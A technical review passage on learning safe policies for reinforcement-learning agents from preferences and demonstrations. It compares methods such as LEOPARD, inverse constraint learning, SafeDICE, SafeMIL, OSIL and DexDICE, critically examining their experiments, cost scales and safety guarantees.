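Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks: the running robots Half Cheetah and Ant, the spacecraft Lunar Lander, and Cliff Walking, a grid with a cliff beside the route to the goal. Each run alternated eight times between fitting the reward and training the policy in the simulator, and each result is an average of up to 16 runs. All the feedback was synthetic. Positive demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward, negative ones from policies trained to do as badly as possible, and preferences from a noisy comparison of true rewards.

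One baseline was a staged method. It used DeepIRL, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, to infer a reward from demonstrations, and then refined that reward with preferences. The other, AILP, combines preferences with adversarial imitation, in which a policy learns to behave in ways that a classifier can't distinguish from the demonstrations. With preferences and positive demonstrations available, the final true returns were as follows, taking each baseline's best setting on each task:

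| Method | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| AILP | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| DeepIRL, then preferences | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

These are wide margins, though LEOPARD had some advantages. It used rankings of the demonstrations, which the baselines could not use, and Brown and colleagues set the amount of feedback by finding how much LEOPARD needed to do moderately well. With positive demonstrations alone, LEOPARD still led on three tasks, but on Cliff Walking it scored 580 and DeepIRL scored 849.

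A second experiment varied the mixture. Brown and colleagues scaled down each kind of feedback when they combined it with others, so that a mix of preferences and positive demonstrations had half the usual amount of each. They compared five combinations:

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Positive demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
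| Preferences and positive demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Positive and negative demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

No mixture did best on every task, and several of the differences are within the noise. Preferences with positive demonstrations gave the most consistent results. Replacing some positive demonstrations with negative ones lowered return on three tasks, perhaps because deliberate failures reveal little about the mistakes of a policy meant to succeed. Cliff Walking is the exception. Brown and colleagues write that the full mixture did best there, but in their final scores, positive and negative demonstrations without preferences beat it by 883 to 514.

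Cliff Walking is also the closest these experiments come to a safety test. The reward is −100 for a fall, 5 for each step at the goal and −1 for every other step. In a 250-step episode, a policy that never falls and never reaches the goal scores −250. Learning from preferences alone scored −252, which suggests policies that avoided the cliff but almost never reached the goal. A high score is harder to interpret, because 20 steps at the goal offset a fall.

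The averages also leave out the most dangerous runs. Brown and colleagues dropped any Cliff Walking run whose return fell below −3,000 after the first round of training, which takes about 28 falls in an episode. They removed three of the 16 runs with positive demonstrations alone, two with preferences added, and two with all three kinds of feedback, but none with preferences alone or with positive and negative demonstrations. An offline learner would not have these falls during training, but someone choosing feedback for a system that learns by trial and error would care about them more than about the final score.

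### Why a good reward can still produce an unsafe policy

The policies in this work usually train online, by interacting with a simulator, a game or their own generated text. The researchers measure return, agreement with the true reward, or users' ratings. Most of the experiments do not test safety, and none checks a policy against a cost budget. Brown and colleagues note that LEOPARD could fit its reward offline if the preferences and the learner's trajectories already existed. With only a log, the recorded drives would have to replace the learner's trajectories, and ranking the demonstrations above all of them would lower the fitted reward for any good drives in the log.

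Even a perfectly fitted reward can produce an unsafe policy. Suppose the person's judgements follow return minus *w* times cost, with *w* = 0.1. As in the earlier calculation, drive A then scores 6 and drive C scores 5.7, so a policy that maximises the fitted reward drives like A on every trip, at a normalised cost of 1.6. The method has learned the person's trade-off correctly, but its penalty on cost is too small to enforce the limit.

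A slightly larger penalty would change the policy completely. At *w* = 0.11, C scores 5.67 and A scores 5.60, so the cost falls from 40 to 3. People's judgements would hardly change. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would prefer A to C 57% of the time with the smaller penalty and 48% with the larger one, so it would take over a hundred answers about this pair to tell the two penalties apart reliably. The calculation also does not use the budget.

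Implied penalties have been too weak in some cases and too strong in others. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine has to resurface to survive. Ibarz and colleagues added a small penalty for the end of a game, but the program could outweigh the penalty by staying underwater and shooting enemies, so it never learned to resurface. In Montezuma's Revenge, a human judge marked down clips in which the character died, and the resulting policy was passive.

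Palan and colleagues' experiment with the robot arm also produced penalties that were too large. They had 15 people train a real arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, once with five demonstrations alone and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. People preferred the robot trained with both a demonstration and questions. In several cases, the reward learned from demonstrations alone put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. When the obstacle was closer to the arm in a test than it had been in training, the robot did not try to reach the goal.

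### When a large enough penalty would work

The penalty in these cases was the wrong size, and a single reward could have worked with a different one. In the four-drive example, C comes first for any *w* between about 0.108 and 1.33, so a designer who could set *w* anywhere in that range would get a safe and useful policy from one reward. Above 1.33, the top choice is D, which is safe but earns a return of only 2.

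Finding the range requires information that the feedback does not contain. A single learned score gives no way to increase the weight on cost alone, so the designer would need separate estimates of return and cost, with cost on the same scale as the budget. The designer would also need to estimate the expected cost of the policy that each penalty produces, to know when to stop raising the penalty. The Lagrange multiplier method works this way when every logged step comes with its true reward and cost.

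Even then, a fixed penalty may not carry over to new conditions. If a quieter road let drivers like A earn 12 instead of 10 at the same cost, the minimum safe penalty would rise from 0.108 to 0.162. A reward with *w* = 0.11 would then favour A again, although the budget had not changed. The best policy that meets the budget on average mixes A and C to use it exactly, but this mix gets the highest score only at the penalty where A and C tie. At that penalty, driving like A on every trip scores just as high, so maximising the reward doesn't guarantee the right proportions.

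Alternatively, the judge could build the limit into the preferences by always ranking an over-budget trajectory below one within budget. The judge would then have to know the budget, watch whole trajectories and add up their costs. The reward would also need access to the cost so far, since the same minor bump may be acceptable early in a trip but break the limit near the end. A judge who knows the budget and can add up the costs could instead supply a safety label for each trajectory.

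## Inferring what is unsafe from demonstrations

A single fitted reward mixes safety with everything else a judge cares about, so many methods estimate harm separately, as a constraint or a cost function. When safe experts demonstrate a task and pass up behaviour that would have earned more reward, that behaviour was probably forbidden. Methods can also compare recordings of behaviour to avoid with ordinary recordings, because the differences between them are probably what made the behaviour unsafe.

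### Inverse constraint learning

Inverse constraint learning uses trajectories from safe experts and a known reward function to infer the constraint the experts obeyed. Drives A, B, C and D from the earlier example have returns of 10, 7, 6 and 2. If an expert who wants the highest return drives like B, the learner can infer that A is forbidden, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it. The learner can't infer whether C or D is allowed, because the expert would have preferred B either way. This reasoning assumes that the expert achieves the highest return the constraint allows. If an overcautious expert drives like C, the learner will infer that B is forbidden too, although B is within budget.

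Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, observe that several tasks often share one constraint. A kitchen robot should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. For a single task, a simplified version of their objective is

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\ J(\pi_c, c) - J(\pi_E, c), \qquad \pi_c = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r)\ \text{ subject to }\ J(\pi, c) \le \delta,$$

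where J(π, f) is the expected total of f when policy π acts, π<sub>E</sub> is the expert's policy, *r* is the known reward and δ is a small allowance. Training alternates between two steps. The first trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current guess at the constraint. The second trains a classifier to distinguish that policy's states from the expert's, and raises the cost of states that only the policy visits. At first nothing is forbidden, so a car might cut across a grass verge. No expert did that, so the verge becomes costly and the next policy has to find another route. The learner usually has to run each policy to see where it goes, which offline learning rules out.

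### Why many constraints fit the same demonstrations

Many sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, from one that forbids everything the expert didn't do to one that blocks only the more rewarding alternatives. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, explain that researchers therefore look for the smallest set that accounts for the demonstrations, although an exhaustive search is intractable. The smallest set can leave out real dangers. For example, if a road's verge is both dangerous and slow to drive on, the expert's reward already explains why nobody drove on it, so the smallest set doesn't forbid it. A car that follows this set would then drive across the verge if a new task made it a useful shortcut.

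Some of the ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) compares an expert who avoids every failure with one who avoids every state from which failure is inevitable, such as that of the car speeding towards a wall in the earlier example. A policy that never fails can never enter such a state, and avoiding all such states is enough to prevent failure. The two rules therefore allow the same policies and have the same best ones, so safe demonstrations cannot be used to determine which rule the expert follows.

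Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the larger set, which includes every state from which failure is inevitable. They tested this with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, using demonstrations for about 200 pairs of start and goal positions. The learned constraint roughly matched the region of inevitable collision, which is larger for a car that turns and changes speed less sharply. A constraint learned from lorries could therefore make a sports car too cautious. The larger set helps an offline learner that controls the same kind of vehicle as the one in the log, because its boundary marks the last point at which the vehicle can still avoid a crash. But the proof also requires the expert to visit every safe state at least occasionally. In a log with gaps, the same classifier would also mark safe but unvisited states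 as forbidden.

Other ambiguities come from what the learner assumes about the expert. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming a single type of expert whose reward is fully known. If one driver avoids a road because it is dull, a learner that attributes the same tastes to everyone may conclude that the road is forbidden. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar problem with physical constraints. The path of a robot's hand as it opens something may fit both a sliding joint and a hinge. The paper proposes having the robot make exploratory movements to distinguish the two, but an offline learner cannot do this.

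These problems show up in experiments with real demonstrators. Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, all with zero cost, and trained each method with three random seeds. In one task, where a robot only had to stay inside a boundary, VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints, reached a cost of 5.5, against 392 for an ordinary unconstrained algorithm. In another task, where the robot had to reach goals among scattered hazards, inferring a constraint didn't lower the cost. VICRL's cost was 63, while PPO, an ordinary unconstrained algorithm, had costs of 57 and 61 in two configurations. SafeQIL, the method that Papadopoulos and Vouros propose, lowers the estimated value of states that look unlike the demonstrations instead of inferring a constraint. It reduced the cost in the hazard task to 34, but earned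 less than half of the human demonstrators' reward. All of these methods interacted with the simulator during training.

### Imagining the unsafe alternatives

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) infers constraints without any such practice. Its method, CF-KKT, first uses the expert data to learn a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, randomly changes the expert's actions, and predicts the outcome. If an altered version has a higher predicted reward than the original, including the reward expected after the stretch ends, the method treats it as unsafe and trains the constraint function to give it a high average value.

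As in the choice of B over A, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert's trajectory is the best one allowed and the predictions are exact, any alternative with higher reward must break the constraint somewhere. Neither condition holds exactly in practice. An error in the learned model can make an alternative look more rewarding than it is, and the method will then forbid something harmless. A second part of the training loss keeps the demonstrations themselves on the permitted side. This part also uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe the best point within a limit. Roughly, where the expert could have gained more reward by acting slightly differently, the constraint must have prevented it.

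Zhang and colleagues tested CF-KKT on five simulated robots with ten seeds, mainly against ICSDICE, an earlier offline method. CF-KKT learned its constraint from 50,000 steps of safe expert data, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 steps from policies that might break the constraint. CF-KKT's final policies broke the constraint on 35% to 97% fewer steps than ICSDICE's. In a 1,000-step episode, violations fell from 87.5 steps with ICSDICE to 2.8 with CF-KKT on one walking task, and from 110.6 to 17.6 on a hopping task. The constraint permits no violations, so CF-KKT's policies were still not fully safe.

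Knowing the form of a constraint makes the problem much easier. When Zhang and colleagues specified that the constraint was a line the robot must not cross, the learner estimated the line's position as −2.98 from a single demonstration by a running robot. The true position was −3. For a four-legged robot, however, the estimate was −2.05.

### SafeDICE

All of these methods need the reward, or a good estimate of it, because without it we can't infer anything about safety from an expert's choice to avoid the verge. A second group of methods instead starts with a few non-preferred demonstrations and a large pool of unlabelled ones. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) notes that non-preferred demonstrations often accumulate naturally, such as recordings from crashed cars or toxic chatbot replies that users have reported.

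SafeDICE treats the pool as a blend of two policies, one preferred and one non-preferred. Let *d*(s, a) be the share of time that a policy spends taking action *a* in state *s*, with later steps counting for less. If a fraction α of the pool is non-preferred, then

$$d^U = (1-\alpha)\,d^P + \alpha\,d^N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d^P = \frac{d^U - \alpha\,d^N}{1-\alpha},$$

where U, P and N stand for the unlabelled pool, the preferred behaviour and the non-preferred behaviour.

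As an invented example, suppose that drivers do only three things:

| Behaviour | Non-preferred drivers | Pool | Pool minus 0.4 × non-preferred | Estimated safe drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Brake at a red light | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Run a red light | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Here α is 0.4, and the last column divides the remainder by 0.6. Nobody tells the learner the value of α, so SafeDICE uses the lowest ratio of pool frequency to non-preferred frequency for any behaviour. For cruising the ratio is 1, and for running a red light it is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which is the right answer. The method relies on there being at least one thing that unsafe drivers do and safe drivers almost never do. If safe drivers do it at most ε times as often, the estimated distribution is off by at most ε in total variation, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1. (Jang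 and colleagues give the slightly smaller bound ε/(1 + ε), but their proof has a sign error.)

A classifier trained to distinguish non-preferred steps from pool steps gives the ratios. SafeDICE then solves an optimisation problem to find the closest distribution that some policy could produce. Finally, it clones the pool, giving more weight to steps common in this distribution.

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated tasks, with five runs each. Its average cost was lower than that of plain cloning and three other baselines on every task. However, the data fit the method's assumption that the pool is a blend of two policies, because Jang and colleagues made each task's pool by mixing trajectories from one policy trained to respect the constraint and another trained to ignore it. In real traffic, most drivers fall somewhere between those two policies.

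### SafeMIL

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, compare groups of trajectories instead of estimating a mixture. They borrow from multiple instance learning, in which labels apply to bags of items and not to the items themselves. Each bag holds *K* trajectories, all drawn either from the non-preferred set or from the pool. If a fraction *p* of the pool is preferred, a bag from the pool contains at least one preferred trajectory with probability

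$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

At *p* = 0.1, this is 57% for a bag of 8 and almost 100% for a bag of 128.

A bag's score is the average learned cost of its trajectories, and a Bradley-Terry loss trains the cost function to score non-preferred bags higher than bags from the pool. Comparing bags is more reliable than comparing single trajectories. Suppose two non-preferred drives cost 40 and 60, and three drives from the pool cost 0, 20 and 60. In one of the six possible pairs the pool drive costs more, and in another the costs are equal. But the averages are 50 and about 27, so when bags are large, the non-preferred bag almost always has the higher average cost. Burnwal and colleagues' formal argument covers only the case where all non-preferred trajectories have similar costs.

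SafeMIL fills its bags with 5- or 10-step pieces of trajectories instead of whole ones, to make better use of limited data. It then trains the policy by behaviour cloning on the pool, weighting each trajectory τ by exp(−Ĉ(τ)/β), where Ĉ is the learned cost. With β = 0.5, as in the experiments, a trajectory whose learned cost is higher by 1 gets about 14% of the weight. Because the policy can only imitate recorded behaviour, the pool must contain some safe trajectories.

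Burnwal and colleagues used six DSRL tasks and five seeds, with 50 non-preferred trajectories and a pool of 200. Their cost scale subtracts the cost of COptiDICE, a method with access to the true rewards and costs, instead of using a budget, so 0 means the same cost as COptiDICE. Besides plain cloning and SafeDICE, they tested two other forms of weighted cloning. DWBC takes its weights from a classifier, and T-REX-WBC takes them from a reward that ranks pool trajectories above non-preferred ones.

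| Task | Cloning the pool | SafeDICE | DWBC | T-REX-WBC | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 18.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 142.6 | 118.4 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 41.0 | 44.6 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circle | 83.4 | 65.4 | 84.7 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 10.3 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Button | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.4 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

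SafeMIL had the lowest cost on four tasks, with large margins on the speed-limited robots, but T-REX-WBC did far better on the circling task. On the button task, even plain cloning had a lower cost than COptiDICE, so matching COptiDICE there doesn't show that a method is safe. SafeMIL's average on that task also understates its risk, because the cost in the worst fifth of its episodes was 97 higher than COptiDICE's. Burnwal and colleagues say that SafeMIL's median performance is 3.7 times better than the best baseline, but ratios mean little on a scale that can go below zero.

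The table also casts doubt on the common criticism that SafeDICE is weak because it assumes the pool contains only low-cost and high-cost behaviour. Burnwal and colleagues built this pool to match that assumption, using only the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of trajectories, yet SafeDICE clearly improved on cloning on at most two tasks. Part of the problem may be its estimate of α, which is the lowest ratio anywhere in the pool. One overconfident classifier output can push this estimate towards zero, and SafeDICE then subtracts almost nothing.

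### OSIL

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) still ranks non-preferred behaviour as costlier, but allows the pool to contain behaviour at every level of cost. It also goes beyond reweighting the recorded trajectories by training a critic to predict the future cost of the policy's own actions.

The first stage learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each step. A neural network turns each state and action into a vector *z* of length 1, and a final layer turns the vector into a cost. Two losses train this model together. The contrastive loss makes steps from the same short piece of a trajectory have similar vectors. For two steps *t* and *t′* from the same piece, it is

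$$-\log \frac{e^{z_t\cdot z_{t'}/\eta}}{\sum_k e^{z_t\cdot z_k/\eta}},$$

where *k* runs over all the steps in the training batch and η controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is small when the two vectors are more alike than *z<sub>t</sub>* is to the rest of the batch. Neighbouring steps therefore tend to get similar costs, which makes sense if danger builds up gradually. Removing this loss made the policies costlier on every task except the swimmer.

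The other loss applies the Bradley-Terry model to a non-preferred piece τ<sub>N</sub> and a piece from the pool, τ<sub>U</sub>:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat{C}(\tau_N)}}{e^{\hat{C}(\tau_N)} + e^{\hat{C}(\tau_U)}},$$

where Ĉ is the sum of the learned costs, with slightly less weight on later steps. The loss treats the non-preferred piece as the costlier one in every pair. Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that this is false for some pairs, because the pool contains costly trajectories too.

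The pieces are only five steps long, so many comparisons have no right answer. On the goal task, non-preferred trajectories had a mean cost of 84 and pool trajectories 39. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each harmful step costs 1, about 92% of non-preferred steps and 96% of pool steps are harmless, so most pairs would be ties. Training can still work because the errors tend to cancel out. If a behaviour is equally common in both sets, the loss raises its predicted cost when it appears in a non-preferred piece and lowers it when it appears in a pool piece. Behaviour that is more common in the non-preferred set ends up with a high predicted cost.

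That behaviour need not be harmful. If the only recorded crashes happened at night, the model could learn to penalise darkness. The test data have a milder form of this problem. On all six tasks, the non-preferred trajectories also have higher average returns than the pool, so the model could learn to penalise fast progress. For a robot with a speed limit, this is nearly the same as penalising harm, but not for a robot that must reach goals among hazards.

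### Replacing the missing reward with imitation

OSIL has no reward to maximise, so it assumes that the pool already performs the task well. Burnwal and colleagues justify copying the pool with a bound on the return *J* of a policy π:

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_U) - \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D_{\max}(\pi_U,\pi)}.$$

Here π<sub>U</sub> is the policy that produced the pool, and Δ is the most that a single action can change the expected return. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight, and *D*<sub>max</sub> is the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence between the action probabilities of π and π<sub>U</sub> in any state. If π stays close to π<sub>U</sub> in every state, its return cannot be much lower than that of π<sub>U</sub>.

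The guarantee is weak in practice. At the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, a divergence of 0.01 allows a loss of 20Δ. A safe policy also has to depart from the pool wherever the pool is unsafe, so the bound is loosest when the policy needs to change most. OSIL only keeps the average divergence small, so the divergence can still be large in rare situations.

The final loss combines cloning with the cost critic:

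$$-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim U}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim U}\big[Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

The first term is behaviour cloning on the pool. In the second, Q predicts the total learned cost of an episode that starts in state s₀ and follows π. The weight κ rises when the policy's first action has a higher predicted cost than the recorded one, and falls when it has a lower one. If the policy's predicted cost is higher by 1 in every case, κ is about 2.7 times its base value.

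This loss doesn't contain the cost budget, so a designer can't directly set it to 50 instead of 25. The Lagrange multiplier described earlier rises until the policy meets a stated limit, whereas κ depends on a comparison with the pool and on a base value that the designer picks. As in other offline methods, training also favours actions whose cost the critic has underestimated, and only the cloning term limits this.

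### How OSIL performed

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on the same six DSRL tasks with five seeds. They compared it with cloning, DWBC, SafeDICE and PPL, a preference-based form of weighted cloning like T-REX-WBC, but not with SafeMIL. The pool held every trajectory with more than half of the maximum reward, whatever its cost. The 50 non-preferred trajectories also exceeded this reward threshold but came from the 30% with the highest cost. Across all tasks, OSIL's cost was about 2.8 times lower than that of the best baseline, with similar returns. Most baselines also learned low-cost behaviour on the walker task. SafeDICE performed similarly to plain cloning on most tasks.

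The figure of 2.8 depends on the scale, where 0 is the cost of Constrained Decision Transformer, a method trained with the true rewards and costs, and 1 is the highest episodic cost. If these two costs were 20 and 420, a policy with a cost of 40 would score 0.05 and one with a cost of 76 would score 0.14. The second score is 2.8 times the first, but the second policy's actual cost is only 1.9 times as high. Both policies would exceed a budget of 25. The result shows that OSIL came close to Constrained Decision Transformer, but not that it stayed within a particular budget.

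A more direct test of the learned cost is to replace it with the true one. On the three speed-limited tasks, this made almost no difference, so the ranking was good enough there. On the circling task, OSIL did better with the true cost. On the goal and button tasks, policies trained with the learned cost had low cost but earned less reward than those trained with the true cost. This is consistent with the learned cost partly penalizing progress as if it were unsafe, though other errors in the learned cost could have the same effect.

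Burnwal and colleagues tested the assumption of a skilled pool by repeating the circling and goal tasks with a pool that also contained low-reward trajectories and with non-preferred examples that were both unsafe and bad at the task. None of the methods learned a safe policy. Most of the pool still had high returns, so the policies copied skilled driving, including unsafe behavior that the non-preferred examples no longer showed. Because both datasets changed at once, the test can't separate the effect of a weaker pool from that of unrepresentative examples. Either way, a designer would need to know which recordings show good performance before using OSIL. DexDICE, the method of Seo and colleagues, takes that information as input, in the form of a few high-performing demonstrations.

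## Combining cautious demonstrations with high-performing ones

Few demonstrators are both careful and fast, so Seo and colleagues propose collecting two sets of demonstrations: a safe set from people who follow the rules but may be slow, and a high-performing set from people who do the task well but may break the rules. Their method, DexDICE, learns from a few demonstrations of each kind and a larger unlabelled pool, without a reward or cost function. If the safety rules change, someone has to relabel the safe demonstrations or record new ones, but the high-performing ones remain useful.

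Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024) had already combined the two kinds of demonstration in *Safe CoR*, for a learner that could practise and knew its true reward and cost. They scored each state by whether it was closer to the fast expert's states or to the safe expert's. The learner earned a small bonus for resembling the fast expert, but doing so also added to its cost. On a simulated task where a robot had to reach goals among hazards with a cost limit of 25, this method lowered the cost of four of five existing algorithms. It brought two of them under the limit, while another still had a cost of 35. An offline learner without a reward or cost function has to learn from the recordings alone.

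### Why copying both sets fails

The simplest approach is to clone both sets together. The policy then copies each style about as often as it appears in the data, so its cost depends on the mix of recordings collected. With equal numbers of drives like A (return 10, cost 40) and D (return 2, cost 0), the expected cost is 20, which is within the budget of 25. With three drives like A for every one like D, it is 30. Blending two styles can also be worse than copying either one. If one driver passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, a policy that learns the average steering angle will hit it.

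Another approach is to imitate the high performers but penalise the policy for straying from the safe demonstrators. *DemoDICE*, by Kim, Seo and colleagues (2022), does something similar with expert and imperfect demonstrations. As before, *d*(s, a) is the share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair, with *d*<sub>P</sub> for the high performers and *d*<sub>S</sub> for the safe demonstrators. Adapted to these two sets, the method minimises

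$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_P) + \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_S),$$

where *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. The weight α controls the closeness penalty.

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose drivers can crawl, drive briskly within the speed limit, or speed:

| Behaviour | Safe drivers | Fast drivers | Closeness penalty, α = 1 | Support constraint |
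|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Drive briskly | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Speed | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The closeness penalty makes the policy crawl 60% of the time, even though brisk driving is safe and the fast drivers prefer it. The last column uses a support constraint instead. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero, so this constraint allows anything safe drivers do, however often they do it. The resulting policy does not speed and otherwise keeps the fast drivers' proportions.

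Lowering α makes the policy crawl less, but it also weakens the protection against speeding when estimates are imperfect. If safe drivers never speed but the learner estimates that they speed 0.1% of the time, the policy speeds 4% of the time at α = 1 and 37% of the time at α = 0.1. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same dilemma for imitation from mediocre data. Its remedy applies little penalty to a behavior until the policy does it more than a fixed number of times as often as it occurs in the data.

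Support constraints come from ordinary offline reinforcement learning. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) argues that the error in an action's estimated value depends much more on whether the data cover the action than on how often it appears. The constraint in that paper keeps the policy where its value estimates are reliable. DexDICE uses the support of the safe demonstrations alone, so its constraint also has to keep the policy safe.

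Seo and colleagues compared the two constraints on an 11-by-11 grid with unsafe zones, which is small enough to solve exactly. They tuned both constraints and averaged the results over 50 random layouts. When the safe demonstrations were poor at the task, the closeness penalty lowered the policy's return, while the support constraint kept return high and cost low.

### How DexDICE finds its policy

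DexDICE searches for the best distribution *d* and then derives a policy from it. The stationary distribution of a policy π is

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

where γ is the discount factor and 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Dividing *d*(s, a) by the total for state *s* gives the probability that the policy takes action *a* there.

Many distributions don't correspond to any policy, because a car can't spend time somewhere without first getting there. The flow constraint rules these out:

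$$\sum_a d(s,a) = \gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a} d(\bar s,\bar a)\,T(s\mid\bar s,\bar a) + (1-\gamma)\,\rho_0(s).$$

Here ρ₀(s) is the probability of starting in state *s*, and T is the probability of moving there from state s̄ after action ā. The constraint requires the time spent in a state to equal the time that flows into it. If every episode starts in a garage and γ is 0.9, the garage gets a share of at least 0.1 under any policy. The constraint also means that if safe drivers use a fast road but the policy can reach it only through a dangerous junction, the policy has to give up the road to avoid the junction.

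The full problem is to find the distribution closest to *d*<sub>P</sub> that satisfies the flow constraint and puts all its weight on state-action pairs in the safe support. DexDICE solves this by reweighting the pool. If *d*<sub>U</sub> is the pool's distribution, the ideal weight *d*/*d*<sub>U</sub> for each recorded step has a closed form:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_P(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)}\; e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{1}_S(s,a)}\; e^{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)-1}.$$

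The first factor is high for steps that are more common among high performers than in the pool. In the second, 𝟙<sub>S</sub> is 1 for pairs in the safe support and 0 otherwise, so λ controls how strongly the method favours safe pairs. At λ = 5, a pair in the support gets 148 times the weight of an otherwise identical pair outside it. The third factor enforces the flow constraint. It uses a learned value ν for each state to give more weight to steps that lead to states *s′* from which the policy can keep imitating the high performers safely.

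Training adjusts ν and λ together, and λ rises as long as the reweighted distribution gives any weight to pairs outside the safe set. If high performers use such a pair, no finite λ reduces its weight to exactly zero, so training can only approach the ideal solution. The last step is behaviour cloning on the pool with these weights, which does not require running a policy.

### Estimating the safe support

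DexDICE trains two classifiers to estimate the ratios it needs. One distinguishes steps in the high-performing demonstrations from steps in the pool, and the other does the same for the safe demonstrations. For the safe set, an ideal classifier that gives equal weight to both sources outputs C = *d*<sub>S</sub>/(*d*<sub>S</sub> + *d*<sub>U</sub>), so C/(1 − C) is the ratio *d*<sub>S</sub>/*d*<sub>U</sub>. An output of 0.75, for instance, means a step is three times as common in the safe demonstrations as in the pool.

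The method would ideally compare safe behaviour with unsafe behaviour, but it has no examples marked unsafe. Seo and colleagues therefore treat the pool as a mixture in which a fraction η is safe and the rest follows an unsafe distribution *d*<sub>N</sub>. Rearranging the mixture gives

$$\frac{d_N}{d_S} = \frac{1}{1-\eta}\,\frac{d_U}{d_S} - \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

If 40% of the pool is safe and a pair is 2.2 times as common in the pool as in the safe data, the pair is (2.2 − 0.4)/0.6 = 3 times as common in the unsafe data as in the safe data. DexDICE doesn't need the safe fraction η, because the pool-to-safe and unsafe-to-safe ratios rank pairs in the same order whatever η is. SafeDICE, by contrast, has to estimate the proportions of its mixture.

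The formula assumes that the safe part of the pool behaves like the safe demonstrators. If the pool also contains fast, safe drivers, the formula counts their distinctive behaviour as unsafe.

The ranking also doesn't determine a cutoff. The pair in the example is suspicious, but safe drivers use it too, so it belongs to the true safe support. DexDICE sets the cutoff to reject a small fraction κ of the steps in the safe demonstrations, starting with the lowest-scoring. The main experiments use κ = 0.01.

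Seo and colleagues measured how often the classifier scored a random safe pair above a random unsafe one on 11 tasks. The rate ranged from 0.64 to 0.95; random guessing would give 0.5. The classifier had the highest rate of five methods on nine tasks, but its rate was below 0.75 on five of the 11, where the estimated support is only a rough guide to safety.

### The zero-violation theorem

Seo and colleagues prove that a policy confined to the estimated safe support never enters the unsafe region, with probability at least 1 − δ. The unsafe region here means every pair in the pool that safe demonstrators never use. The theorem has these conditions:

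- Every pair that the safe demonstrators use is actually safe.
- The safe steps that set the cutoff are independent samples.
- With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the classifier's score is within ε of the ideal score for every pair.
- The ideal score is above 2ε for safe pairs, except for rare ones.
- The policy's use of each pair is at most a fixed multiple of the pool's.
- The rejected fraction is large enough: κ > κ₀ + √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of safe steps and κ₀ is the fraction of them with low ideal scores.

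A pair that safe demonstrators never use has an ideal score of zero, so its learned score is at most ε. Under the conditions, the cutoff is above ε, so the method rejects every such pair.

The benchmark experiments don't meet these conditions. An episode counts as a "safe" demonstration if its total cost is below 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task, so it can still contain unsafe steps. Consecutive steps of one episode also aren't independent. Even if they were, with ten episodes of 1,000 steps and κ₀ at zero, a 95% guarantee would require κ to exceed 0.0136. At the κ of 0.01 used in the experiments, the guarantee would be at most 73%.

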